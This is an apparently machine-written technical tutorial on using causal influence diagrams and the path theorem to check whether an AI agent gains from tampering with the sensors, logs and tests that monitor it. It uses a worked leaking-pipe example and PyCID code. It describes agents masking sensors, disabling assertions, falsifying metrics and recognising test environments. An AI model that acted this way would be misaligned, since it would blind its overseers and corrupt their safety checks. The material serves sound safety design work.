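# Using causal influence diagrams to test whether an AI system gains from controlling the measurements that check it

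## The diagrams and the measurements they describe

A causal influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem. Its nodes represent an agent's decisions, the things those decisions may affect, and what counts toward the agent's objective. Its arrows run from causes to effects. Decision analysts invented influence diagrams in the 1970s to help people make good decisions. AI safety researchers now use the causal version to work out what a system with a given objective would gain by influencing some part of its surroundings.

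Safety checks on an AI system rely on instruments such as sensors, log files, test suites and evaluators (people or programs that grade the system's output). The system may be able to affect these instruments, so a reading of "safe" can come either from a safe system or from one that has interfered with the reading. For some designs, a test on the system's causal influence diagram can show that an agent pursuing its objective perfectly would gain nothing by interfering. People disagree about whether such a result should count towards certifying a system as safe.

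Some AI agents have already interfered with the checks on their work. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) cites work in which agents disabled assertions (lines that stop a program when a condition fails), leaked the answer labels or falsified intermediate metrics. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) describes an older case in which diesel cars' software detected an emissions test and switched to a low-emissions mode until the test ended. People had written that deception into the software, and the measuring equipment worked correctly while the car behaved differently from normal. An agent that falsifies a metric acts on the measurement itself, which a diagram can represent directly if the measurement has its own node.

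Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, use the term "guaranteed safe AI" for approaches that seek a quantitative safety guarantee from a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world, including uncertainty, and must cover every future effect relevant to the specification. The safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces an auditable certificate that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. The certificate is ideally a proof, but it may instead be a bound on the probability of a violation. One specification they mention is that the AI has no incentive to influence any part of the external world, which is meant to be sufficient for safety but not necessary. An influence diagram can express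 a narrower condition, that the AI has no incentive to influence one particular sensor. The diagram would then serve as a rough world model, and inspecting its arrows would serve as the verifier.

### A leak and its sensor

Suppose an agent looks after a leaking pipe, and a sensor reports the pipe's state to a supervisor. The agent makes a choice D between repairing the leak, which works with probability 0.9, masking the sensor, which always succeeds, and doing nothing. The variable S is 1 if the leak is gone and 0 if it continues, and C is 1 if the sensor is intact and 0 if the agent has masked it. The reading O equals S when C is 1, and is always 1, meaning safe, when C is 0. The agent's utility U is O minus 0.3 if it tries to repair the leak, O minus 0.1 if it masks the sensor, and O if it does nothing.

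The diagram has arrows from D to S and from D to C, since the agent can act on the pipe or on the sensor. Arrows also run from S and C to O, and from O to U. An arrow from D to U represents the cost. There is no arrow from S to U, so the objective rewards the reading and does not directly reward a dry pipe. There is also no arrow from D to O, so the agent can change the reading only by changing the pipe or the sensor.

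D is a decision node and U is a utility node. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) call the remaining nodes chance nodes. They draw decisions as rectangles, utilities as octagons and chance nodes as circles or rounded boxes. Some later papers use diamonds for utilities and call chance nodes "structure nodes". If there are several utility nodes, the agent maximises their sum. A measurement variable is any node that people or software rely on to check the system. In the leak diagram, both C, the sensor's condition, and O, its reading, are measurement variables.

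An arrow from X to Y means that X may directly affect Y. Omitting the arrow is a stronger claim, that X has no direct effect on Y whatever numbers are later assigned to the diagram. The arrows cannot form a loop, so if a sensor reading influences the agent and the agent then influences the sensor, the diagram needs a separate node for the sensor at each time.

In older influence diagrams, a missing arrow does not show that one thing has no effect on another, because an arrow between uncertain quantities records only that one is probabilistically relevant to the other. Heckerman and Shachter (2013), in *A Decision-Based View of Causality* (a 1994 conference paper, dated 2013 online), work through a bet on a fair coin. The chance of winning is one half whether the bettor calls heads or tails, so an ordinary influence diagram that leaves out the coin needs no arrow from the call to the win.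 Yet on any particular toss, the call affects whether the bettor wins. They reserve the name "causal influence diagram" for diagrams in which, once a node's parents (the nodes with arrows into it) have their values, no decision makes any further difference to the node. Anyone looking for tampering needs this stricter kind, because a diagram drawn from correlations in past data could lack an arrow from an action to a log entry that the action changes.

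Heckerman and Shachter also define causation relative to the available decisions. No decision can affect a person's genotype until gene therapy becomes an option, and then a decision can cause it to change. Similarly, in the leak example, if masking were not an option, the arrow from D to C would disappear and the agent's best remaining action would be to repair.

Arrows into a decision are information links, which indicate what the agent can observe when it chooses. The leak diagram has none, so the agent chooses without observing anything. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues illustrate information links with a system that recommends a calorie intake to improve a user's fitness. The best intake depends on the user's physical activity, which the system cannot observe, but it can see the step count from a fitness tracker. An arrow therefore runs from activity to step count, and an information link,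 drawn as a dotted line, runs from step count to recommendation. The step count is also a measurement, but the recommendation does not affect it because the step count comes first.

### From a diagram to a model

A diagram specifies which variables can affect which. To compute what an agent should do, one also needs the effects themselves, which come from a formalism that combines influence diagrams with structural causal models. *Influence Diagram Retrospective* (Howard and Matheson, 2005) dates influence diagrams to the mid-1970s, when a single picture replaced unwieldy decision trees. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed structural causal models, in which each variable is a function of its causes and a random term. The statistician Philip Dawid proposed combining the two in 2002, and the current line of work on AI incentives began with Everitt, Ortega and colleagues in 2019. *Agent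 Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) credits Dawid with the idea and gives the combination its present name, the structural causal influence model. Researchers have since extended it to several agents and, as *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) recounts, applied it to reward tampering, where a system modifies its own reward function.

A structural causal influence model consists of a diagram, a random term for each node, a probability distribution over those terms (which are independent of one another), and a function for every node except the decisions. Each function gives the node's value from its parents and its random term. In the leak model only S needs any randomness. Let ε be 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. Then:

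- S = ε if D is repair, and 0 otherwise
- C = 0 if D is mask, and 1 otherwise
- O = S if C = 1, and 1 if C = 0
- U = O − cost(D)

The agent supplies the decision's function, called the policy, which takes whatever the agent observes, possibly with some randomness, and returns a decision. Once the policy is in place, the model is an ordinary structural causal model, and every variable has a definite probability distribution. An optimal policy maximizes expected utility. The leak diagram has no information links, so a policy there is a choice of one of the three actions or a lottery over them.

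| Action | Cost | Probability that S = 1 | C | Probability that O = 1 | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Mask | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Masking has the highest payoff, at 0.9, compared with 0.6 and 0 for the other actions. Any lottery over the actions yields a weighted average of these payoffs, so masking for certain is the only optimal policy. Under this policy, the supervisor always reads "safe" and the pipe always leaks. If the penalty for masking were more than 0.4, repair would be optimal, even though the diagram would have the same arrows.

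An intervention sets a variable from outside. In Pearl's notation, do(C = 1) replaces the function for C with the constant 1 and leaves every other function alone, as if a technician restored the sensor after the agent had acted. With the masking policy in place, the reading under do(C = 1) is the true one, O is 0, and the agent ends up with −0.1, the deduction for a mask that had no effect. The policy stays fixed while C changes. An agent that knew about the technician in advance would repair the leak and expect 0.6, but that is a different calculation because it lets the agent choose again.

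### Utility if only one variable had been different

In the leak model, masking disables the sensor and carries a penalty of 0.1. To judge whether the agent benefits from its effect on the sensor, we have to separate that effect from the action's other effects. Everitt, Fox and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, describe a hypothetical environment in which the agent has two copies of its decision. One copy influences the world only through a chosen variable, such as the sensor, and the other influences it in every other way. Changing the first copy while holding the second fixed isolates what the agent gains through that variable.

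In words, the quantity is the utility the agent would receive if only C took the value that some other decision d would give it. The notation reads from the inside out. $C_d$ is the value C would take if the decision were d, and $U_c$ is the utility under the intervention do(C = c), with the agent's actual decision otherwise in force. Putting the first inside the second gives $U_{C_d}$, a nested counterfactual:

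$$U_{C_d}(\varepsilon) = U_c(\varepsilon), \quad \text{where } c = C_d(\varepsilon)$$

The same ε appears on both sides, so the luck of the draw stays as it was and only the route through C changes.

Suppose the agent masks the sensor, and let $d$ be "do nothing". Had the agent done nothing, the sensor would have been intact, so $C_d$ is 1. If we keep the agent's decision to mask but set the sensor to this value, the leak continues, the intact sensor reads 0, and the 0.1 cost of masking still applies, so $U_{C_d}$ is −0.1 instead of 0.9. Actually doing nothing would have given 0. The difference of 0.1 is the cost of masking, which affects U directly through the arrow from D to U and not through the sensor. The recommender example of Everitt and colleagues has the same form. Its nested counterfactual is the number of clicks on one set of posts from a user whose opinions a different set of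 posts has shaped.

The definition of an instrumental control incentive uses this comparison. The incentive is present on a variable when, under every optimal policy, utility would change if that variable alone took the value it would have under a different decision.

Nested counterfactuals are also why the model needs functions, while an ordinary influence diagram needs only probabilities. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, explains the difference with a lawn and a sprinkler, and a variant of that example works as follows. Suppose the grass is healthy 90% of the time with the sprinkler on and 10% of the time with it off. One possible explanation is that nine patches in ten need water and the tenth thrives only without it. Another is that eight in ten need water, one thrives regardless and one dies regardless. Turning the sprinkler on or off and counting healthy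 patches cannot distinguish these explanations. But if a patch is healthy with the sprinkler on, the first explanation implies that it would certainly have died without water, while the second implies that it had a one in nine chance of surviving.

Some statisticians object to the functions for this reason. Carey reports the criticism that quantities combining incompatible interventions rest on assumptions that no experiment could test, even in principle. Dawid proposed the hybrid in 2002 but later preferred a decision-theoretic approach to causation without deterministic functions, which he considered philosophically and mathematically simpler (Dawid 2014).

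The objection doesn't matter for the leak as described, because the function for C has no random part and an engineer could confirm it by trying each action once. It starts to matter if masking is unreliable. Suppose masking works with probability 0.8 and the agent chooses to repair, and we want its expected utility if C alone were changed to the value masking would give it. The answer depends on how often masking would have failed in the runs where the repair fails, and no run includes both a repair and a mask. If whether masking works is independent of whether the repair works, as the definition of a structural causal influence model assumes, the expected utility is 0.68. Without that assumption, it could be anywhere from 0.6, which is the expected utility of repair without the change to C, to 0.7.

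## The graphical test for an incentive to control a variable

In 2021 Everitt and colleagues turned the nested counterfactual into a definition. A model with a single decision D has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X, in a decision context **pa**, if every optimal policy π\* satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d}\mid \mathbf{pa}] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U\mid \mathbf{pa}]$$

A decision context is one set of values for everything the agent observes before it chooses. The left side is the expected value of the nested counterfactual, and the right side is the agent's actual expected utility. The agent in the leak example observes nothing, so it has only one context and we can ignore the condition.

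The formula leaves open whether one d must work for every optimal policy or whether d can depend on the policy. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) had explicitly required that, for every optimal policy, there be some context that can occur and some alternative decision d for which the two sides differ. The distinction matters when the agent is indifferent between actions. Suppose masking the sensor carries a utility penalty of 0.4, so that masking and repairing both yield 0.6. Utility changes for an agent that repairs if C takes its masked value, and for an agent that masks if C takes its unmasked value. No single d works for both policies, but each policy has a d that works, so on the 2020 wording there is an incentive on C. With any other penalty, one action is strictly better and the two readings agree.

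With the original penalty of 0.1 for masking, the only optimal policy is to mask, which gives a utility of 0.9. The results for the three variables between the decision and the utility are then as follows.

- The sensor's condition C. Either of the other actions would leave the sensor intact, and the nested counterfactual is then the −0.1 already found. There is an incentive on C.
- The reading O. Doing nothing would make the reading 0, which leaves the agent with −0.1. Repairing would make it 1 nine times in ten, which leaves the agent with 0.8. Both differ from 0.9, so there is an incentive on O.
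- The pipe's state S. Repairing would stop the leak nine times in ten. But the agent has masked the sensor, so the reading is 1 whatever the pipe does, and utility stays at 0.9. There is no incentive on S.

The supervisor would want the opposite pattern, in which the pipe matters to the agent and the sensor doesn't.

### The path theorem

The verdicts above depended on the numbers in the model, but the theorem of Everitt and colleagues uses only the arrows in the graph. A graph admits an incentive if at least one model with that graph has it. A diagram with a single decision admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it has a directed path from the decision through X to a utility node.

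The leak diagram has the paths D → S → O → U and D → C → O → U, so it admits the incentive on S, C and O. If the objective instead rewarded a dry pipe directly, an arrow from S to U would replace the one from O to U. The diagram would still admit the incentive on S, through the path D → S → U. C and O would still depend on the decision, but neither would have a path to U, so the theorem would rule out an incentive on either, whatever the costs and probabilities.

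The test is sound, meaning that it never rules out an incentive that exists in some model. To prove this, suppose no directed path goes from D through X to a utility. Then at least one of two paths must be missing, the one from D to X or the one from X to a utility, because together they would form a path from D through X to a utility.

1. Suppose there is no path from D to X. Fix a draw ε of all the random terms and go through the nodes in causal order. A node that does not descend from D receives the same inputs and the same random term under every decision, so it has the same value. X is such a node, and therefore $X_d(\varepsilon) = X(\varepsilon)$. Setting X to the value it already has changes nothing, so $U_{X_d}(\varepsilon) = U(\varepsilon)$.
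2. Suppose instead there is no path from X to any utility. The same argument, started from X, gives $U_x(\varepsilon) = U(\varepsilon)$ for every value x. That includes the value X would have under d, so again $U_{X_d}(\varepsilon) = U(\varepsilon)$.
3. In both cases the two utilities agree on every draw. Their averages therefore agree in every context, and there is no incentive.

The argument doesn't assume that the policy is optimal, so the equality also holds for a clumsy or random agent. It doesn't use the probabilities of the draws either. This matters for the complaint that nested counterfactuals rest on assumptions no experiment could test. In the example of the unreliable mask, the expected utility depended on how often two events that never happen in the same run would have coincided. When the path is missing, that frequency is irrelevant because the utilities are equal for every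 draw. Carey accepts the complaint when someone wants to measure how strong an incentive is, but is less concerned about it when the graph alone settles the matter.

The other half of the theorem is completeness, which means that if the path exists, some model with that graph has the incentive. Everitt and colleagues prove this by constructing such a model. Suppose the path is D = Z₀ → Z₁ → … → Zₙ = U, with X somewhere along it. The decision is 0 or 1, every later node on the path copies the node before it, and everything off the path is 0. Then U equals D, so the only optimal policy is to choose 1, which gives a utility of 1. If the decision stayed at 1 but X took the value it would have under the decision 0, the nodes after X would copy that 0 and utility would be 0. So there is an incentive to control X.

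For the pipe's state, this construction gives a world where S = D, O = S and U = O, the reading ignores the sensor's condition, and neither repairing nor masking has a cost. This world fits the leak diagram because an arrow means only that one thing may affect another. Completeness therefore means that no test based on the graph alone could clear more variables. The engineer's own model may still lack the incentive, and the original leak model has none on S.

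Carey's thesis extends the theorem from one variable to a set. A graph admits the incentive on a set of variables exactly when a path from the decision to a utility passes through at least one of them. An engineer with forty sensors and log files can therefore check them one at a time. If no such path goes through any of them, the agent also gains nothing by changing several together.

### Why the arrows must be fully causal

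Heckerman and Shachter's condition for a causal influence diagram is that no decision makes any further difference to a node once its parents have their values. Everitt and colleagues show with a small example that this condition is too weak for this test, and the leak has the same problem.

In the leak model, the sensor is masked exactly when the agent chooses to mask it. The reading O can therefore be written as a function of the pipe S and the decision D, without the sensor C: O is 1 if D is mask, and S otherwise. The resulting diagram has an arrow from D to O and none from C to O. It predicts the same outcomes for every action and satisfies the older condition. But C now has no path to the utility, so anyone applying the theorem would conclude that the agent has no incentive to control the sensor.

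An experimenter cannot tell the two diagrams apart by trying each action and recording what happens. They would have to change the sensor separately, for instance by sending the technician to uncover it after the agent has masked it, and see whether the reading changes. This tests the arrow from the sensor to the reading, which matters most for a safety check.

### A recent use of the theorem

*MONA* (2025) applies the theorem to a method for training agents that act over many steps. In ordinary reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), an action gets credit for all the reward that follows. Under MONA, it gets credit only for its immediate reward and an overseer's approval. In the diagram for one action under ordinary training, every later state and reward lies on a path from the action to a utility. Under MONA, the only variables on such a path are the state that the action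 produces, the immediate reward and the approval.

The paper's theorem is that a MONA agent "has" a control incentive on the variables of the current step and none on those of later steps. The path test fully supports the claim about later steps, which holds for any numbers. For the current step, the test shows only that the graph allows an incentive. Whether a particular agent has one depends on the task, as it does for the pipe.

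### When masking is too expensive

If the penalty for masking rises from 0.1 to 0.5, masking yields 0.5 and repairing yields 0.6, so the only optimal policy is to repair. The agent then leaves the sensor intact, and the supervisor gets a true reading.

There is still an incentive to control C. If the agent makes the repair, which subtracts 0.3 from its utility, but C takes the value that masking would give it, the reading is 1 even in the one case in ten where the repair fails. The agent's expected utility then rises from 0.6 to 0.7. When the penalty for masking was small, the same kind of change to C lowered the agent's utility from 0.9 to −0.1. The definition requires only that the two utilities differ, so both cases count as incentives.

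An incentive on a sensor therefore means that controlling the sensor matters to the agent's utility, but the agent may still not tamper with it. In this model the agent leaves the sensor alone because the only action that covers it also abandons the repair, and the 0.1 doesn't make up for losing the repair.

The alarm is somewhat informative, even though it may look false. Suppose an update gives the agent a fourth action, repairing the pipe and masking the sensor, with a penalty 0.05 larger than for the repair alone. The agent will take this action because it yields 0.65 rather than 0.6, and it would do the same for any extra penalty below 0.1. An engineer's earlier calculation that repairing was best would no longer hold once the fourth action was available. A missing path gives more protection, because no change in penalties or probabilities creates an incentive, and neither does a new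 action that works through the arrows already drawn.

The higher price also creates an incentive on S. Suppose the agent repairs, but S alone takes the value it would have had if the agent had done nothing. Then the sensor reports a leak and the agent gets −0.3. So the same diagram gives an incentive on two of the three variables under one set of prices and on all three under the other. The theorem does not establish how often an incentive that a graph admits actually exists.

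An agent can also change a variable that it has no incentive to control. Suppose the sensor has a power light that goes out when the agent masks the sensor, and no reward depends on the light. No path runs from the light to the utility, so there is no incentive on it. But at the low price of masking, the agent always masks the sensor, so the light always goes out. Carey and colleagues warn that the lack of an incentive on one variable means little in practice if another variable acts as its proxy, since an incentive on the proxy can lead to the same decisions. The definition deliberately excludes side effects, which they cover with a separate concept, the impact incentive.

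### What an agent would control if it could

Decision analysts had an older question, which was how much a decision maker would gain from being able to set a variable directly. A variable X has positive value of control if

$$\max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \;<\; \max_{\pi,\, g^X}\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U_{g^X}]$$

where $g^X$ is a new function for X, which the agent picks along with its policy.

When masking carries a penalty of 0.1, all three variables in the leak example have positive value of control. An agent that could set the pipe to dry, the sensor to covered, or the reading to 1 would do so, then do nothing else and get 1, where the best it could get before was 0.9. The pipe variable, S, has value of control but no instrumental control incentive. The test for an instrumental control incentive holds the agent's policy of masking fixed, and a dry pipe doesn't help an agent that masks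 anyway. Value of control lets the agent choose again, so if the pipe is set to dry, the agent can skip masking and avoid the 0.1 penalty.

In 2019 Everitt and colleagues called positive value of control an "intervention incentive" and gave the first complete graphical test for it. A year later, Carey and colleagues objected that the concept includes variables that don't shape an agent's behaviour. For example, a chess program would always have an intervention incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation, even though it has no move that brings this about. They therefore introduced the instrumental control incentive, which requires that the agent can influence the variable as well as benefit from doing so.

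The older concept, value of control, is still useful when the diagram may be wrong. The 2019 paper cites a demonstration that a player of Super Mario can make the game run arbitrary code with the right sequence of moves. A diagram drawn from the rules of the game would have no arrow from the moves to the code that keeps score. That code would therefore have no control incentive, but its value of control would be positive.

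A log can pass the path test because it has no path to the utility or because the decision has no path to it, and the first is safer. A log with no path to the utility still passes if the engineer forgot an arrow from the decision to the log. A log that does lead to the utility would fail once that forgotten arrow was added. Checking value of control as well shows which case applies.

### What an agent would want to know

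Two more tests concern what the agent learns before it acts. A variable has value of information if the agent could expect more utility by observing it before deciding. This test applies only to variables the decision does not affect, since an agent cannot observe a result of its choice before choosing. That excludes S, C and O.

We can add a variable that qualifies. Let W be 1 if a repair would work and 0 if it would fail, replacing the random term in S, and suppose a survey could reveal W in advance. If masking reduces the agent's utility by 0.1, the survey has no value, because masking is best either way. If masking reduces it by 0.5, an agent that knows W will repair when W is 1, for a utility of 0.7, and mask when W is 0, for a utility of 0.5. Its expected utility is 0.68, against 0.6 without the survey, so the value of the information is 0.08. The survey also leads the agent, which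 would otherwise always repair, to mask the sensor in one case out of ten.

The graphical test for value of information uses d-separation, a rule for reading off a graph whether one variable can carry information about another once we know the values of a third set Z. Consider every path between the two variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows. A path is blocked if either of these holds:

- it passes through a node in Z along a chain (A → B → C) or a fork (A ← B → C), with B as that node;
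- it passes through a collider (A → B ← C) where neither B nor any descendant of B is in Z.

If Z blocks every path between the two variables, it d-separates them and they are independent given Z. Unlike conditioning on the middle variable of a chain or fork, conditioning on a collider can open a path, because learning a common effect makes its causes informative about each other.

A graph admits value of information on X if, after we add an arrow from X to the decision, X is not d-separated from the utilities downstream of the decision, given the decision and everything else the agent observes. In the leak example, the path W → S → O → U is open when we condition only on D, so the graph admits value of information on W.

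The 2019 paper gives a way to do this by hand. You mark the decision and all the other observations, then check that some utility lies downstream of the decision. From that utility you walk backwards against the arrows, without passing through a marked node. At any unmarked node you may turn and walk forwards, and if you reach a marked node while walking forwards, you turn and go backwards again. The variables the agent might want to observe are those you can reach this way, except any downstream of the decision.

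Now suppose the agent sees both the survey result W and a log entry L that a clerk copied from it, sometimes wrongly. The only route from L to the utility that does not go through the decision is L ← W → S → O → U. This route is blocked because it forks at W, which the agent knows. L is therefore a nonrequisite observation, meaning that an optimal agent does not need it. Deleting the arrows into the decision from all such observations gives the minimal reduction of the graph.

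The deletion is harmless because some optimal policy ignores the nonrequisite observations. We can construct one by taking any optimal policy and having it act as though each of those observations had a fixed value. This doesn't lower expected utility, because those observations carry no further information about the utility.

A graph admits positive value of control on X if and only if its minimal reduction has a directed path from X to a utility. The log entry has such a path in the full graph, L → D → U, because the agent reads it. The minimal reduction lacks this path, so an agent that already sees the survey would gain nothing by rewriting the log. W, however, keeps a path through the decision, so an agent can have a reason to control a measurement purely to improve its own information. That reason may be benign, as with the fitness recommender in the 2019 paper, which would gain from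 better firmware in the step counter.

### Which variables an agent responds to

The minimal reduction also gives the test for a response incentive. A variable has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it, meaning that some intervention on the variable would change the decision on some draw. A graph admits a response incentive on X if and only if the minimal reduction has a directed path from X to D. With masking at 0.5 and the survey available, W has a response incentive and L does not. S, C and O cannot have one because they come after the decision.

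Designers often want a response incentive for safety, since an agent should respond to its shutdown button, but they often want to avoid one when fairness is the concern. Everitt and colleagues describe a university that predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Race affects which school a student attends, and the school affects the grade. Race has no value of information once the predictor knows the school, but every optimal predictor still responds to race through the school. Removing the school from the predictor's inputs removes the response incentive.

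Completeness is harder to prove here than for the control incentive. If X is not d-separated from a utility, the two variables are dependent in some model, but this doesn't establish that observing X would ever improve a decision. Nielsen and Jensen's attempted proof in 1999 failed for this reason. The 2021 paper proves completeness with a guessing game. The utility is the product of the agent's decision and a hidden random sign, +1 or −1, which is the last in a chain of signs. The agent observes only the first sign and, at each collider along the path, whether two neighbouring signs agree. Multiplying these observations gives the last sign, so the agent can match it and earn 1. If the agent can't observe the first sign, no policy has an expected utility above 0.

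### Intent

Courts and philosophers ask whether an agent meant to bring something about, a question close to the control incentive. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) give a causal definition of intention in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. Roughly, an agent who performs an action intends an outcome if it would not have done so had the action made no difference to that outcome.

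*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) refines this. Under its definition, an agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would have been just as good had it also been guaranteed to cause that outcome. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If the money were guaranteed anyway, Bob would leave the garage alone, so he intends to get the money. If the car's destruction were guaranteed anyway, he would still light the fire, so he does not intend to destroy the car.

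Their formal definition allows several outcomes to be the reason together, as long as each is needed, and it ties each outcome to the random draws in which it occurs. They also criticize the 2018 paper's definition of intending a particular outcome. In their example, a recommender system gains when a user keeps watching, and some users fall asleep with the app running. Under the 2018 definition, the system intends users to watch only in the cases where they fall asleep, because that is its best outcome, even though it has no influence over who falls asleep. Under the new definition, it intends them to watch only in the cases where it causes them to.

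We can apply this to the leak with masking at 0.1 by comparing masking, which yields 0.9, with doing nothing. If the sensor were certain to be covered, doing nothing would yield 1, which is at least as good. So the agent intends to cover the sensor, and by the same reasoning it intends the reading of 1. If the pipe were certain to leak, doing nothing would still yield 0, so the agent does not intend the leak.

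Whether the agent intends to influence the sensor depends on which alternative we compare with masking. If the alternative is repairing, guaranteeing that the sensor is covered isn't enough. An agent that repairs under a covered sensor gets 0.7, still short of the 0.9 from masking, because repairing also takes more off its reward than masking does. Carey calls this kind of intent additive and proposes a subtractive kind, which starts from the chosen action and removes its effect. An agent that masks but finds the sensor uncovered gets −0.1, which is worse than the 0.6 from repairing. So relative to repairing, the agent has subtractive but not additive intent to influence the sensor. Ward and colleagues avoid part of the difficulty by requiring only one suitable alternative from a set.

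With a masking penalty of 0.5, the agent repairs the pipe, which leaves the sensor intact. If the sensor were guaranteed to stay intact under every action, doing nothing would yield 0 and masking would yield −0.5, both less than the 0.6 from repairing. The agent therefore has no intent concerning the sensor, although the control incentive is present. It does intend a dry pipe, but it does not intend the leak that remains in the one case in ten where the repair fails.

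The table collects the verdicts. The agent observes nothing, except in the row for response incentives, where it sees W.

| Concept | Present on X when | A graph admits it when | Masking costs 0.1 | Masking costs 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumental control incentive | under every optimal policy, utility would change if X alone took the value another decision would give it | a directed path runs from D through X to U | C, O | S, C, O |
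| Value of control | the agent could gain by choosing X's function | a directed path runs from X to U in the minimal reduction | S, C, O | S, C, O, W |
| Value of information | the agent could gain by observing X first | X is not d-separated from U, given D and the other observations | none | W |
| Response incentive | every optimal policy responds to X | a directed path runs from X to D in the minimal reduction | none | W |
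| Intent (compared with doing nothing) | guaranteeing X's outcome would make the alternative as good | a directed path runs from D through X to U | C, O | S, O |

Intent and the control incentive differ on C, yet Ward and colleagues prove that they share one graphical test. Both depend on what happens to utility when X takes the value it would have had under a different policy. If no path runs from the decision through X to a utility, that substitution leaves utility unchanged for any policy on any draw. Guaranteeing X's outcome then cannot make a worse policy as good as the chosen one, so X is superfluous in any set of reasons. If there is such a path, the agent in the copying model from the completeness proof has both a control incentive on X and an intent to influence it. Choosing 1 yields a utility of 1 and choosing 0 yields 0, but if X were guaranteed to be 1, choosing 0 would also yield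 1.

When applying the same test to intent, Ward and colleagues interpret the model as the agent's own beliefs, because an agent cannot intend an effect it does not foresee. An agent that wrongly believes a log entry affects its reward can therefore intend to change that entry, even if the true diagram has no path through the log to the reward.

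## The case that a missing path certifies a design

To show by calculation that an agent gains nothing from interfering with a sensor, an engineer needs to know how much each action reduces the agent's utility, how likely the action is to work and exactly how the sensor responds, and has to redo the calculation whenever one of these changes. With the path theorem, the engineer doesn't need these details, because a missing path rules out the incentive whatever they are. Everitt and colleagues count it as a strength of the approach that people can draw formal conclusions about a system's incentives without knowing such quantities.

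The result also holds as the agent improves, because better training changes the policy and the soundness proof covers every policy. Other safeguards often depend on what the agent has not yet worked out. A penalty on masking a sensor works until the agent finds a less penalised way to mask it, and a test works until the system meets an input that the testers didn't try. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of ChatGPT, which was tested for several months before its release, yet users got around its safety precautions within a day. They add that testing can't easily rule out a system that recognises the test environment and behaves well only there. The guarantee from a missing path doesn't depend on which inputs anyone tried, but it does require the graph to stay correct, so the theorem no longer applies if the agent opens a new route to the sensor.

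Builders have some control over whether the graph is correct, because the arrows often follow from their choices about the agent and its objective. A programmer decides which variables the reward calculation reads, and therefore which arrows run into the utility node. An administrator decides which files the agent can write to. Neither controls how often a repair succeeds, but the path test doesn't use that rate. Carey describes the ideal case as one where experts know the causal relationships but not their exact form. In the opposite case, someone with abundant experimental data could compute the safety property directly, without the graph. A system that hasn't been built has produced no data, so the graph is most useful at the design stage.

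### The check as a procedure

The test needs two searches through the graph.

1. List the measurement variables.
2. Start at the decision, follow the arrows forwards, and mark every node you reach.
3. Start at the utility nodes, follow the arrows backwards, and mark every node you reach.
4. Report each measurement variable that has both marks. For each of the others, record which mark is missing.

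A node with both marks lies on a path from the decision to a utility. Each search crosses an arrow at most once, so the running time grows in proportion to the size of the diagram. The record in step 4 separates the safer passes, where the variable has no path to the utility, from those that depend on the decision having no path to the variable.

*PyCID* (Fox, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) presents an open-source Python library that runs the test. The user needs to supply only the arrows and the names of the decision and utility nodes, not functions or probabilities. The paper's example is the recommender system that chooses posts to maximise clicks. The library finds value of control on the original opinions of the person who sees the posts, meaning that the recommender could benefit from setting them, but no control incentive, because the posts come later. It does find a control incentive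 on the opinions that the posts influence. Version 0.8 of the Causal Incentives project's *PyCID* package still includes these checks.

### A second sensor that the agent cannot reach

Rewarding a dry pipe directly would remove the system's incentive to control the original sensor. But a reward program has to rely on some measurement of the pipe, and the builder can choose which one.

Suppose the builder installs a flow meter in a locked cabinet. The meter's condition K is 1 if it works and 0 if it is broken. When K is 1, its reading R equals the pipe's state S. When K is 0, R is always 1, meaning safe. The utility is now R minus the cost of the action. The supervisor still watches the original sensor, but the reward program no longer reads it. The arrows are D → S, D → C, S → O, C → O, S → R, K → R, R → U and D → U.

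| Variable | Can the decision reach it? | Can it reach the utility? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, condition of the original sensor | yes | no | clear |
| O, reading of the original sensor | yes | no | clear |
| K, condition of the flow meter | no | yes | clear |
| R, reading of the flow meter | yes | yes | reported |

In PyCID, the whole check is as follows.

```python
import pycid

leak = pycid.CID(
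    [("D", "S"), ("D", "C"), ("S", "O"), ("C", "O"),
     ("S", "R"), ("K", "R"), ("R", "U"), ("D", "U")],
    decisions=["D"],
    utilities=["U"],
)
pycid.admits_ici_list(leak, "D")
```

The criterion picks out S and R, together with D and U, which count because they are the ends of the path.

The report on R is correct, since the agent wants the flow meter to read "safe". To find out how it could get that reading, we can delete S from the graph and search forwards from the decision again. The search now reaches only C, O and U. Every route from the decision to the flow meter's reading therefore goes through the pipe, so the agent can't change the reading without changing the pipe.

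Suppose the flow meter works with probability q. Repairing is then worth 0.7 − 0.1q, masking the original sensor 0.9 − q, and doing nothing 1 − q. Masking is always worth 0.1 less than doing nothing, which is the penalty for masking. If q is above one third, the agent repairs the pipe. If q is below one third, the agent does nothing and relies on a broken meter to report that all is well. In that case the objective fails to get the pipe repaired, but the original sensor is intact, so the supervisor sees the leak.

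The agent could still mask the original sensor as a side effect if doing so saved it money for some unrelated reason.

### Agents that decide more than once

Most agents act many times, but a diagram with a single decision can still represent such an agent if the decision is the choice of a whole policy, as Everitt and colleagues point out. Examining each action separately is more complicated, because the incentive at one decision can depend on what the agent does at the others.

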